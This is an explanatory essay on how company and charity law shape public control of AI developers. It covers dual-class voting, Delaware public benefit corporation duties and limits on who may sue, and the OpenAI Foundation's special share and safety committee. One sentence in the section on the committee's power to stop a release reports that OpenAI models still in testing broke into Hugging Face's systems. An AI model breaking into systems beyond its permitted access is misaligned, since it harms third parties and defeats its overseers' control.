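# Public ownership and nonprofit control of AI companies: what a foundation stake does and does not give the public

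## What a share gives its owner and what a charity is

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, are for-profit companies that also promise to benefit the public. At each, a body with no duty to make profits chooses directors, and each company has set shares aside for public purposes. Supporters and critics disagree about how much the public gets from such arrangements and whether it would get more if governments owned the shares. The dispute is hard to follow without a little company and charity law, because words like "own", "control" and "public" cover several legal positions. The relevant company law is mostly Delaware's, because most large American companies have incorporated there, as Anthropic notes in an account of its governance.

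### Votes and money

A share normally gives its owner two separate kinds of rights. Voting rights give the owner a say in company decisions, above all in the election of directors. Economic rights give the owner a claim on the company's profits and value, through part of any dividend (a payment the company makes to its shareholders) and part of whatever remains if the company dissolves. The owner can also sell the share for whatever a buyer will pay. Votes and economic rights are usually held in the same proportion, so someone with a tenth of the shares casts a tenth of the votes and receives a tenth of each dividend.

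The law does not require that match. The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections after it give every share one vote unless the charter, the filed document that creates the company, provides otherwise. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock*, a charter may divide the shares into classes with "full or limited, or no voting powers", and may separately set what each class receives in dividends and on dissolution. Technology founders often use such classes. Facebook and Google gave their founders shares with ten votes each and sold the public shares with one vote or none, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151*, an online law text. Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta, Facebook's parent, made up only 13.6% of the company's equity but gave him majority control, according to *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a decision of Delaware's Court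 of Chancery, the state's main business court.

Voting control can be separated from the claim on a company's money. Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each, and it adds one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes and no claim on money. The 100 ordinary votes are now 49.9% of the total, so there are about 200.4 votes (100 ÷ 0.499), and the special share has about 100.4 of them. If the company then pays a $1 million dividend, all of it goes to the owners of the ordinary shares.

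| Holding | Votes | Share of all votes | Receives from the dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary share | 1 | 0.499% | $10,000 |
| All 100 ordinary shares | 100 | 49.9% | $1,000,000 |
| The special share | about 100.4 | 50.1% | nothing |

If every ordinary shareholder backs one set of directors and the owner of the special share backs another, the special share owner's candidates win every seat. By default, Delaware gives each seat to the candidate with the most votes, and if a charter departs from one vote per share, the count is of votes rather than shares. An investor with 60 of the ordinary shares would collect $600,000 but lose every contested election.

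Voting control can still affect what shareholders are paid, because the company pays dividends only when the board declares them, and the owner of the special share picks the board. A board that preferred to spend the profits on growth could pay no dividends for years, and the ordinary shareholders would then gain only if their shares rose in value.

The 50.1% has limits as well. If the charter requires two-thirds of the votes for a merger, the owner of the special share can block a merger but needs the support of at least 34 ordinary shares to approve one. If the charter allows cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate all their votes on a few candidates, the ordinary shareholders could together win two seats on a board of five. In a case that non-voting shareholders brought against Fox and Snap, Chief Justice Seitz (2024) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that a charter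 amendment needs the separate consent of a class if it would change that class's "powers, preferences, or special rights" for the worse. So the owner of the special share could not take away the ordinary shares' votes unless the ordinary shareholders agreed in a separate vote.

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* also permits a charter to give one class of stock the right to elect one or more particular directors. Suppose the special share carried the right to elect three of the five directors and no other vote. Its owner would choose most of the board but could not vote when shareholders decided on a merger.

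### What directors do, and for whom

A company's board of directors oversees the people who run it. The board hires and fires the chief executive and settles long-term plans, deciding by majority vote. Shareholders, even controlling ones, do not run the company, and only some major transactions need their consent as well as the board's.

In an ordinary company, the directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, describes two such duties. Under the duty of loyalty, directors must act in good faith for the corporation's best interests and may not use their position for personal gain. Under the duty of care, they must inform themselves before they decide. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, they will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of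 interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

That description does not include people outside the company, and *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* shows how firmly the law excludes them. James McRitchie sued Meta's directors, arguing that because sensible investors spread their money across the whole market, directors serve their shareholders only if they consider the company's effects on the economy as a whole. His complaint attributed several harms to Meta's platforms, including damage to teenagers' mental health and the spread of misinformation. The court had to take the complaint's factual claims as true at that stage of the lawsuit, but Laster still dismissed the case because Delaware directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one firm. In the opinion's example, a company that profits by polluting may harm everyone else's investments, but that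 harm alone does not mean its directors have breached a duty to its shareholders, though they must still obey the law. Laster added that a company could write different duties into its charter.

The rights to elect, remove and sue directors "belong exclusively to the stockholders", as Anthropic puts it. Members of the public who are harmed by a company's decisions have none of these rights unless they own shares.

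The power to elect directors is therefore real but indirect. The owner of the special share in the example cannot order the chief executive to delay a product or cancel a contract. It can choose directors who seem likely to do so, and replace them if they don't. Elections normally come once a year. Between elections, holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason, though if one class elected the director, only that class can remove the director this way. If the charter staggers the directors' terms so that only some seats come up each year, shareholders can by default remove a director only for cause, meaning some serious fault. Directors also owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, whoever elected them. An owner who wants a particular decision therefore has to rely on having picked the right people, and on the directors' knowledge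 that they can lose their seats.

### Why a charity has no owners

A charity can take in more than it spends, and it can own buildings, patents or shares, but it cannot pay the surplus to anybody as profit. The IRS, the federal tax agency, applies this rule to every 501(c)(3) organization, the main American type of tax-exempt charity. None of the organization's net earnings may go to "any private shareholder or individual" with a personal interest in it, though it may pay its staff a fair wage.

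The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* warns founders that a charity's assets are "irrevocably dedicated to charitable purposes". The directors may dissolve the charity, but they cannot take back its property. Whatever remains must go to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes, so nobody has a shareholder's right to what is left.

The charity's directors manage assets that neither they nor anyone else owns. They must use the assets for the charity's stated purposes and invest them prudently. They owe duties of care and loyalty much like those of company directors, but they serve the charity's mission instead of shareholders' returns. California adds safeguards. At least 51% of the directors must be people who, along with their families, take no pay from the charity for work other than serving as a director. If a director has a financial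 interest in a deal with the charity, the other directors must find that the deal is fair and that the charity could not reasonably have got a better one.

Charities choose these directors in different ways. Some have voting members, who elect the board much as shareholders would but have no claim on the money. California does not require a charity to have members, and the sitting directors may elect their own successors. The charity's governing documents may instead name an outside person or body to choose the directors.

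A charity that owns shares in a company receives the dividends, and its board decides how to cast the votes. With 20 of the ordinary shares in the earlier example, it would receive $200,000 and cast just under 10% of the votes. With only the special share, it would win every contested election but earn nothing to spend on its cause. Members of the public hold nothing in either case. A resident who dislikes the directors the charity elects cannot vote against them, and one who would rather fund housing than medical research has no right to redirect the money. The state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, supervises charities on the public's behalf and can sue a charity's directors for misusing its assets, but this protection against abuse gives the public much less than ownership would.

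American law established early that serving the public does not make a private body public. In *The Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a New Hampshire law that had rewritten the college's 1769 royal charter without the college's consent. Although Dartmouth served a public purpose by educating people, the Court classed it as a private corporation. At the time, a public corporation meant one that the state had created for purposes of government and founded on government property.

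### Four meanings of "public"

People debating AI companies use the word "public" in at least four senses, and a company can be public in one sense and private in the others.

In business news, a public company is one whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Anthropic became public in this sense on November 19, 2026, and ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Anyone with the money can buy these shares and gets whatever votes and economic rights the charter attaches to them.

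In politics, public ownership normally means state ownership. A government holds the shares and decides how to vote them, and the dividends go to the government or to a fund it sets up.

The word also describes assets that a charity holds for charitable purposes. It can mislead in American tax law, because most 501(c)(3) organizations are "public charities". The IRS uses that label for charities with a broad base of support, whereas private foundations typically depend on a few large donors. So "public" refers to where the money comes from, not to who chooses the board. The term is "just IRS shorthand", according to an IRS training session, and does not appear in the tax code.

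In Delaware, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. It has shareholders and can pay them dividends. Anthropic, itself a PBC, acknowledges that the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders. The California Department of Justice explains that in California, "public benefit corporation" means a nonprofit charity with no shareholders, and the for-profit version is called a "benefit corporation".

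### What the public might get

Whatever it is called, an arrangement might give the public any of four things: control, income, enforcement and answerability. Control is the power to decide who directs the company or to block some of its decisions. Income is money from the shares that reaches public uses. Enforcement is the power to sue over a broken promise, which requires standing (the legal right to bring that particular claim). A person or body is answerable to the public if it has to explain its decisions to the public and can lose its position when the public is dissatisfied.

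An owner can have one of these without the others. If one charity owns the special share in the example and another owns 20 ordinary shares, the first controls the company but gets no income from it, while the second has $200,000 to spend but can always be outvoted. The attorney general can sue either charity's directors for misusing charitable assets, but has no vote in the company and receives none of its profits. If each charity's board elects its own successors, neither charity is answerable to the public, however well it behaves. If an elected government bought the 20 shares instead, it would have the same income and votes as the second charity, but voters could at least remove the people who manage the shares.

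OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), it added a for-profit business in 2019, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by seven people who left OpenAI to build a company that would put safety more clearly first.

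## What a public benefit corporation must do

Delaware created the public benefit corporation on August 1, 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a practice note for lawyers (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020). Legislators added eight short sections, 361 to 368, to the state's general company law. Ordinary company law applies to anything those sections don't cover. OpenAI Group and Anthropic have both added further arrangements, but the eight sections set the minimum that each company owes the public.

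### The stated benefit

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit for the company to promote. A public benefit is a good effect, or a reduction in bad effects, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders in their role as shareholders. The statute lists examples, including artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects, but companies may choose others. No official is responsible for deciding whether the chosen benefit is worthwhile or precise enough to be meaningful.

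OpenAI Group's charter commits it to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by carrying out or funding AI research. Fried and Reiter (2026) quote the passage in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a critical study of how OpenAI and Anthropic are governed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

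It is hard to say what would count as failing at either of these. If a company promised to plant a tree for every sale, anyone could count the trees. But an AI company could argue that releasing a powerful model early benefits humanity, because people without doctors or tutors gain from it at once, or that holding the same model back does, because it protects them.

The wording can also change. In its 2021 charter, Anthropic promised advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but later versions use different words. The blogger Willison (2026) found the 2021 wording in copies of the filings that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware.

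### The duty to balance

Section 365 requires a public benefit corporation to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public benefit. At an AI developer, the people affected might include employees, customers, workers whose jobs its models can do, and anyone a dangerous model could hurt.

The statute does not define "balances", and Fried and Reiter found no guidance on its meaning there or in any Delaware court decision. They read the statute as letting directors weigh the three interests equally, or give profit 20% and the other two 40% each. They mean this as a warning to investors, but it should worry the public just as much, because the statute does not rule out giving profit 90% and the other two 5% each.

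OpenAI and Anthropic's lawyers describe a PBC's duty to its mission differently. OpenAI's *Our structure* says a PBC "is required to advance its stated mission". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who designed Anthropic's governance, says the form "allows" a board to pursue the mission alongside profit. The second description is closer to how the statute works, because directors must consider the public benefit but can decide how much weight to give it.

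Directors also get strong legal protection for whatever balance they strike. The Delaware Code treats a director as having met the duty if the decision was informed, the director had no conflict of interest, and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict, unless it would create one in an ordinary company. So a director with a large shareholding can vote for the more profitable option and still be treated as having no conflict.

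Even directors who fail that test will rarely owe damages. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance doesn't count as either if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the charter says otherwise. Fried and Reiter report that OpenAI Group's charter excuses its directors from damages in this way. A shareholder who won might get a court order stopping the decision, but no money from the directors.

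### Reporting, joining and leaving

At least once every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement about how it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, the facts measured against those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore both chooses the standards and judges the company's performance against them. The company's charter or bylaws may require more, such as yearly statements, publication or an outside certificate, but the statute does not.

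So the public has no right to see the statement. It is entitled to something similar from OpenAI, because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company calls for "fully public reports at least annually" on progress toward the mission. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the company's plans, lists these reports among the conditions that go beyond what a typical PBC must do. The first report had not appeared when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the company's record in September 2026, though OpenAI's first year was not yet over.

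A company becomes a public benefit corporation (PBC) by writing a public benefit into its charter and identifying itself as a PBC in the charter's heading, and it stops being one by removing both. Both steps used to be harder. The Delaware General Assembly's original act gave appraisal rights to shareholders who objected when their company became a PBC, meaning they could have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still required a two-thirds vote for these changes, in a section on special votes.

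Legislators have since removed both safeguards. Section 363 now only stops nonprofits without shareholders from merging with a PBC. A company can become a PBC or stop being one under the usual rule for charter amendments, in which the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting power approves it. This makes it easier to become a PBC, but it also lets the board and that majority drop a PBC's public purpose unless somebody holds a veto. The OpenAI Foundation has a veto over changes to OpenAI Group's stated benefit.

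### Who may sue

Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty. The people the company is supposed to benefit cannot, because under section 365 directors do not owe "any duty to any person on account of any interest" in the stated benefit. People affected by the company's conduct cannot sue either.

An AI company's directors should weigh the interests of people who may lose work when it releases a new model, such as translators. But a translator who loses most of their work after the release has no claim under section 365, even if the directors never considered those interests. Other laws still apply, so someone injured by a defective product can sue over the injury, but not over the board's failure to balance interests.

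Letting beneficiaries enforce the duty would be impractical. OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity, so any product decision could be challenged in court by any of eight billion people. Charity law handles this problem by having an attorney general act for the beneficiaries. Delaware's attorney general did so when OpenAI restructured, working to see that the nonprofit's interests were "well represented" (Delaware News, 2025). The PBC statute gives no official a comparable role.

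Most shareholders cannot sue either. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares, alone or together, on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so $2 million is enough at any listed company worth more than $100 million.

The 2% rule applies to OpenAI because it is not listed. When OpenAI completed its recapitalization in October 2025, it valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which put the whole company at about $500 billion ($130 billion ÷ 0.26) and the 2% threshold at $10 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft, which held roughly 27%, could each sue alone, but an employee with a few million dollars of stock would need co-plaintiffs holding almost all of the $10 billion. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close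 to $200 billion in September 2026. If that was still 26% of the company, the threshold had risen to about $15 billion.

Anthropic's listing lowered the amount of stock a plaintiff must hold to $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. Under the 2% rule, a plaintiff would have needed $35 billion of stock, based on the company's value of $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. OpenAI's threshold would fall the same way if it listed.

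Many funds and some wealthy individuals can afford a few million dollars in shares, but they face other obstacles. A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, must generally have owned shares when the board made the disputed decision, so someone who objects to a reckless product launch generally cannot buy shares afterward in order to sue. Any money recovered in such a suit goes to the company. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2018) applied the ownership threshold only to derivative suits, but the current text applies it to every suit over the balancing duty, including one that a shareholder brings for their own loss.

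Shareholders also have little reason to sue a company for putting profit ahead of the public, because winning would reduce the value of their own shares. A few might do it on principle. But the board's duty also covers shareholders' financial interests, so an investor could equally sue the board for giving those too little weight.

### A takeover bid and a delayed model

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the form by contrast with Twitter, an ordinary company that Elon Musk took over in 2022 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). In his view, Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused to sell because they thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. An ordinary board may reject a bid that it honestly considers too low, but Twitter's board could not make that argument because Musk had offered far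 more than its advisers thought the company was worth.

If Twitter had been a PBC with healthy public debate as its stated benefit, its directors could have rejected Musk's takeover bid. A shareholder angry at losing the premium could have sued, but would have had to show that the board was uninformed, had a conflict of interest or acted irrationally. Directors who had studied the bid and Musk's record would very likely have won.

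The directors would very likely have won in court if they had accepted the offer, too. They could have weighed public debate against an unusually large payment and chosen the payment. Users who feared the sale could not have sued, and the shareholders with enough stock to sue were the ones receiving the money. If the directors had refused, investors who wanted the premium could have elected a new board that would sell.

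Suppose an AI company has a model ready that would bring in $300 million a month, and its safety researchers ask for two more months of testing. The delay would cost $600 million in revenue. The directors of an ordinary company could probably agree to it, because a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and courts defer to careful business decisions. Their legal position would be weaker if the danger threatened outsiders but not the company. Under the reasoning in the Meta case, harm to outsiders does not count unless it also hurts the company or its shareholders. The directors of a PBC can give that harm as their reason and record it in the minutes.

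The difference between a PBC and an ordinary company grows with the amount of profit given up. Fried and Reiter note that managers of ordinary companies get away with giving up profit for the public good when the amounts are modest or the occasions rare, while a PBC's managers can do it on a large scale, openly and for years. Managers of either kind of company could probably get away with delaying one model by two months. A standing policy of holding back every new model for six months, with the cost visible in each quarter's results, would be much safer in a PBC.

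But the PBC's directors could also release the model at once. They might reason that a competitor will launch something similar within weeks, that customers will benefit, and that the revenue will pay for more safety research. Some people of sound judgment would agree, so the decision would stand. A board that refused to look at the test results would not meet the statute's standard, since its decision would not be informed. Even then, a qualifying shareholder would have to sue, and by then the model might already be in use.

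OpenAI Group is an exception, because its charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. An ordinary PBC has no such committee. This one's power to request delays comes from OpenAI's own arrangements and its agreements with the attorneys general.

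### The form in practice

Few PBCs have listed shares, and Ortutay notes that those that do are much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. They include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems. Veeva went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and converted in 2021, so at least some stock market investors accept the form. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would be how a board behaves when the public benefit is expensive. These companies offer less evidence of that, because an eyewear company, for example, seldom has to decide whether its product is too dangerous to sell.

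The courts have offered little evidence either. Fried and Reiter quote practising lawyers who wrote in 2022 that thousands of cases guide ordinary companies and none deals specifically with PBCs. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter still found no decision on how boards should balance competing interests. The lack of cases is weak evidence that boards have behaved well for nearly thirteen years, because few people are allowed to sue and those few have little to gain. Compliance with the reporting duty is also hard to check from outside, because the statements go to shareholders and need not be published.

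The clearest failure among AI companies happened at xAI, which Musk set up in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, not Delaware's. Its stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment ...". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada required a yearly assessment by an outsider and a published report, which is considerably more than Delaware requires.

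xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It made no announcement. A year later, Musk's own lawyer was still describing xAI in court filings as a public benefit corporation, according to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's reporting. The change came to light when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, found the company's filings. CNBC's experts noted that xAI had never published an impact report. This is one company, controlled by one man, but it shows that stricter reporting rules achieve little when nobody enforces them and the company can simply leave.

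### What permission is worth

Defenders of the form can accept nearly all of this and still think it valuable, mainly because they think it protects directors from their own investors. Suppose a large shareholder threatens to sue unless the company drops a costly safety policy. An ordinary board has to explain how the policy will eventually make shareholders richer, and it may not believe its own explanation. A PBC's board can reply that the policy protects the public and that the law lets it make that choice. The shareholder's lawyers will know the suit would probably fail. The shareholder can't claim to have been misled, either, because a PBC must disclose its status in its charter, on its share certificates and in every notice of a shareholders' meeting.

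The best support for this argument comes from critics of the two companies. Fried and Reiter, who worry about investors, conclude that the PBC duties at OpenAI Group "will not provide much protection to investors". That is bad for anyone buying the shares, but it gives a director more freedom to put safety first.

Directors face pressure from investors as well as from lawsuits. An investor can decline to put money into the next funding round, and shareholders in an ordinary PBC can vote out directors who cost them too much. The statute doesn't protect against either, and it doesn't make directors use the freedom they have. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain objected to OpenAI's plans partly because the directors of a PBC have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter creates one. Anthropic's lawyers had seen a similar gap two years earlier. They treated PBC status as a starting point,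 and their essay for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described the trust they added as the company's main innovation. The trust chooses directors but has no money at stake.

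## How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI

Investors in OpenAI Group cannot elect directors, as investors in an ordinary public benefit corporation can, because the company's charter reserves that power for the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have made the nonprofit a minority shareholder that funded charitable work but did not control the company. OpenAI dropped that plan after "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The recapitalization of October 28, 2025 left the nonprofit in control.

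The nonprofit still lost some power. It used to have what Not For Private Gain calls management-level control of the business. Now it picks the company's directors, can veto certain decisions and has a special say on safety, but it doesn't manage the company.

### Who owns the shares

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI.

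Those percentages are out of date. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it had raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, the new investors got about 14% of the company (122 ÷ 852). Everyone else's percentage would have shrunk by about a seventh, taking the Foundation's from 26% to roughly 22%. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which is about 23% of $852 billion. Both results are estimates, because OpenAI's page on its structure gives only the closing figures.

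A stock market listing would probably shrink the Foundation's percentage again, since companies usually list to sell new shares. OpenAI had filed its initial paperwork by July 2026. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work still to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The new target was 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

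### Money in one stock, power in another

The Foundation owns two kinds of stock in OpenAI Group. Its ordinary shares are its foundation stake, and they gain or lose value along with everyone else's. Under the California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI, its Class N stock gives it the "sole power and authority" to appoint the Group's directors, and also the power to remove them, for as long as it holds that stock. The Foundation's board can do either by its own vote, without a meeting of the Group's shareholders.

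There may be only one share of Class N stock. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy describe "a special share" in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups that has criticized the restructuring. According to an incorporation service's post, *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the charter authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, which is consistent with a single special share. The number of Class N shares doesn't affect their power, which comes from the rights the charter attaches to the stock.

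The Class N stock also comes with vetoes. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its charter that states its mission;
- merge, sell itself or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that can vote in elections of directors;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder more than other shareholders.

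The Foundation's veto over new voting shares doesn't cover Class B common stock issued in acquisitions. The agreement doesn't explain what vote on directors this stock carries. It may be a vote on removing them, since only the Foundation can appoint them.

### What "almost complete" control leaves out

Aguilar and Bracy describe the Foundation as having "almost complete control over the composition of the company's board". Its control is incomplete because other shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain, citing the charter, reports that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can remove a director, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Delaware's default rule would have given the other shareholders less power, since normally only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause.

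Both attorneys general apply the word "sole" only to the Foundation's power to appoint directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, a news article published when the deal closed, credited the Foundation with the sole power to both appoint and remove them.

Investors who want to remove a director, such as one who keeps voting to delay new models, need two-thirds of the votes, and the Foundation can vote its ordinary shares against them. At closing, the other shareholders held 74% of the shares. Assuming one vote per ordinary share and a threshold of two-thirds of all votes, removal over the Foundation's objection would have taken about 90% of their votes (66.7 ÷ 74). Microsoft could have blocked removal by siding with the Foundation, because the remaining shareholders together held only 47%. Removal becomes easier if the Foundation holds fewer ordinary shares.

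| Foundation's ordinary shares | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director it supports |
|---|---|
| 26% (at closing) | 90% |
| 23% (estimate for 2026) | 87% |
| 10% | 74% |
| None | 67% |

Investors who won such a vote still could not choose the replacements. The Group has nine directors, so investors could remove three in a year, and the Foundation would fill all three seats. Not For Private Gain still argues that the removal right weakens the Foundation, because investors can use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission, and new appointees would know what had happened to their predecessors. But at current shareholdings the investors would have to be almost unanimous, so I consider this a real but fairly small limit on the Foundation's control.

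A charter amendment needs both the Foundation's consent and a majority of the voting power. The Foundation picks the board, so it can probably get an amendment proposed. But the California agreement mentions no general vote for the Class N stock. If there is none, the Foundation has only the votes from its 22% or 23% stake and must win over other shareholders to reach a majority. The Foundation can stop the company from dropping its mission, but in that case it could not add a stricter duty to the charter by itself. Not For Private Gain found no charter amendments between the recapitalization and September 2026.

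The vetoes also leave out most of what a company does, including choosing the chief executive, setting prices, lobbying and signing military contracts. The Group's board and managers decide those things. If the Foundation dislikes a decision, it can replace the directors but can't give them orders.

### Selling every ordinary share

Aguilar and Bracy warn investors that the Foundation could sell its whole equity stake and still control the board. It would work like this:

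1. The Foundation sells its ordinary shares, for perhaps $190 billion at the March 2026 price. The buyers get the economic rights and whatever votes those shares carry.
2. The Foundation keeps its Class N stock. The power to appoint directors lasts as long as it holds that stock, and the California agreement sets no minimum holding of ordinary shares.
3. The buyers cannot elect directors, and the company cannot give them that right without the Foundation's written approval.
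4. The buyers can join other shareholders in removing up to a third of the board in a year, but the Foundation appoints the successors.
5. The shareholders cannot take away the appointment power by amending the charter, because an amendment that singles out the Class N holder needs the Foundation's approval too.

The sale would have disadvantages for the Foundation. The other shareholders could remove a director with two-thirds of their votes instead of 87%. The Foundation would also fall below the 2% stake it needs to sue over the balancing duty, though an owner that can replace the directors has little need to sue them. It would gain much less from later growth in the company's value, but it would keep its warrant, which gives it additional shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

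Investors might reasonably dislike having a board chosen by a charity that loses little when the share price falls, but the public could benefit. A Foundation that held cash instead of shares could support a costly delay without reducing its own budget, whereas one that still held its shares would bear part of the cost.

The Foundation could instead keep its ordinary shares and give up the Class N stock. It would then be a minority shareholder, much as under the December 2024 plan. The California agreement leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, which must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

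### The power to stop a release

The Foundation's most specific power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, a group of Foundation directors that oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can require measures to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release", even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

A committee of one corporation normally has no authority over another, so the California agreement required the Foundation and the Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. That right must match the committee's practice before the recapitalization. The committee's authority goes back to a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on September 15, 2024. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the resolution, so outsiders know that the committee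 can stop a release, but not which decisions need its approval or how early they must be submitted.

It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. Its oversight covers "model development", and a broad reading of "mitigation measures" would include a halt to training, but the published terms mention halting only releases. A model can do harm before release, as when OpenAI models still in testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026.

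The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the Group's. He may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors. The agreement does not require the committee's other members to stay off the Group's board.

These part-time directors oversee a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group, although it had hired people to make grants. But the Group must provide staff, research and access to its models free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the board could require the Group to provide them.

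Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see that as the Foundation's job. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the public benefit corporation as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

### What counts as a safety question

On safety and security issues, the Group's own directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. In the Meta case, Laster said a company could make this kind of change to directors' duties in its charter. The rule is in the charter's article on the company's public benefit, so nobody can amend it without the Foundation's approval.

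In the earlier example of a two-month safety delay, OpenAI Group's directors could not, under the rule, count the $600 million in lost revenue as a loss to shareholders. They could still treat the revenue as a means to the mission, by arguing that it pays for safety research or keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful competitors.

Aguilar and Bracy object that the charter does not define "safety and security decisions", and they are right as far as the public documents show. The California agreement, which sets out what the charter's rule must contain, doesn't really define them either. It applies the rule to "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", including everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, so any matter the committee acts on is covered. But the committee's own remit is "safety and security processes and practices", which relies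 on the same undefined words. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not explained how it interprets them, according to Not For Private Gain.

Under any definition, releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is a safety question, and the price of a subscription is not. Harder cases include lobbying against a safety law, supplying a model to the military, or moving computing power from safety research to a new product. The directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests if they treat such a decision as a safety question, but may give those interests a great deal of weight if they treat it as ordinary business. The directors themselves decide which it is, at least at first, and investors will seldom complain if they treat few decisions as safety questions.

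### The same people on two boards

By October 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom also sat on the Group's board: Taylor, Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The other two directors, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, sat only on the Foundation's board.

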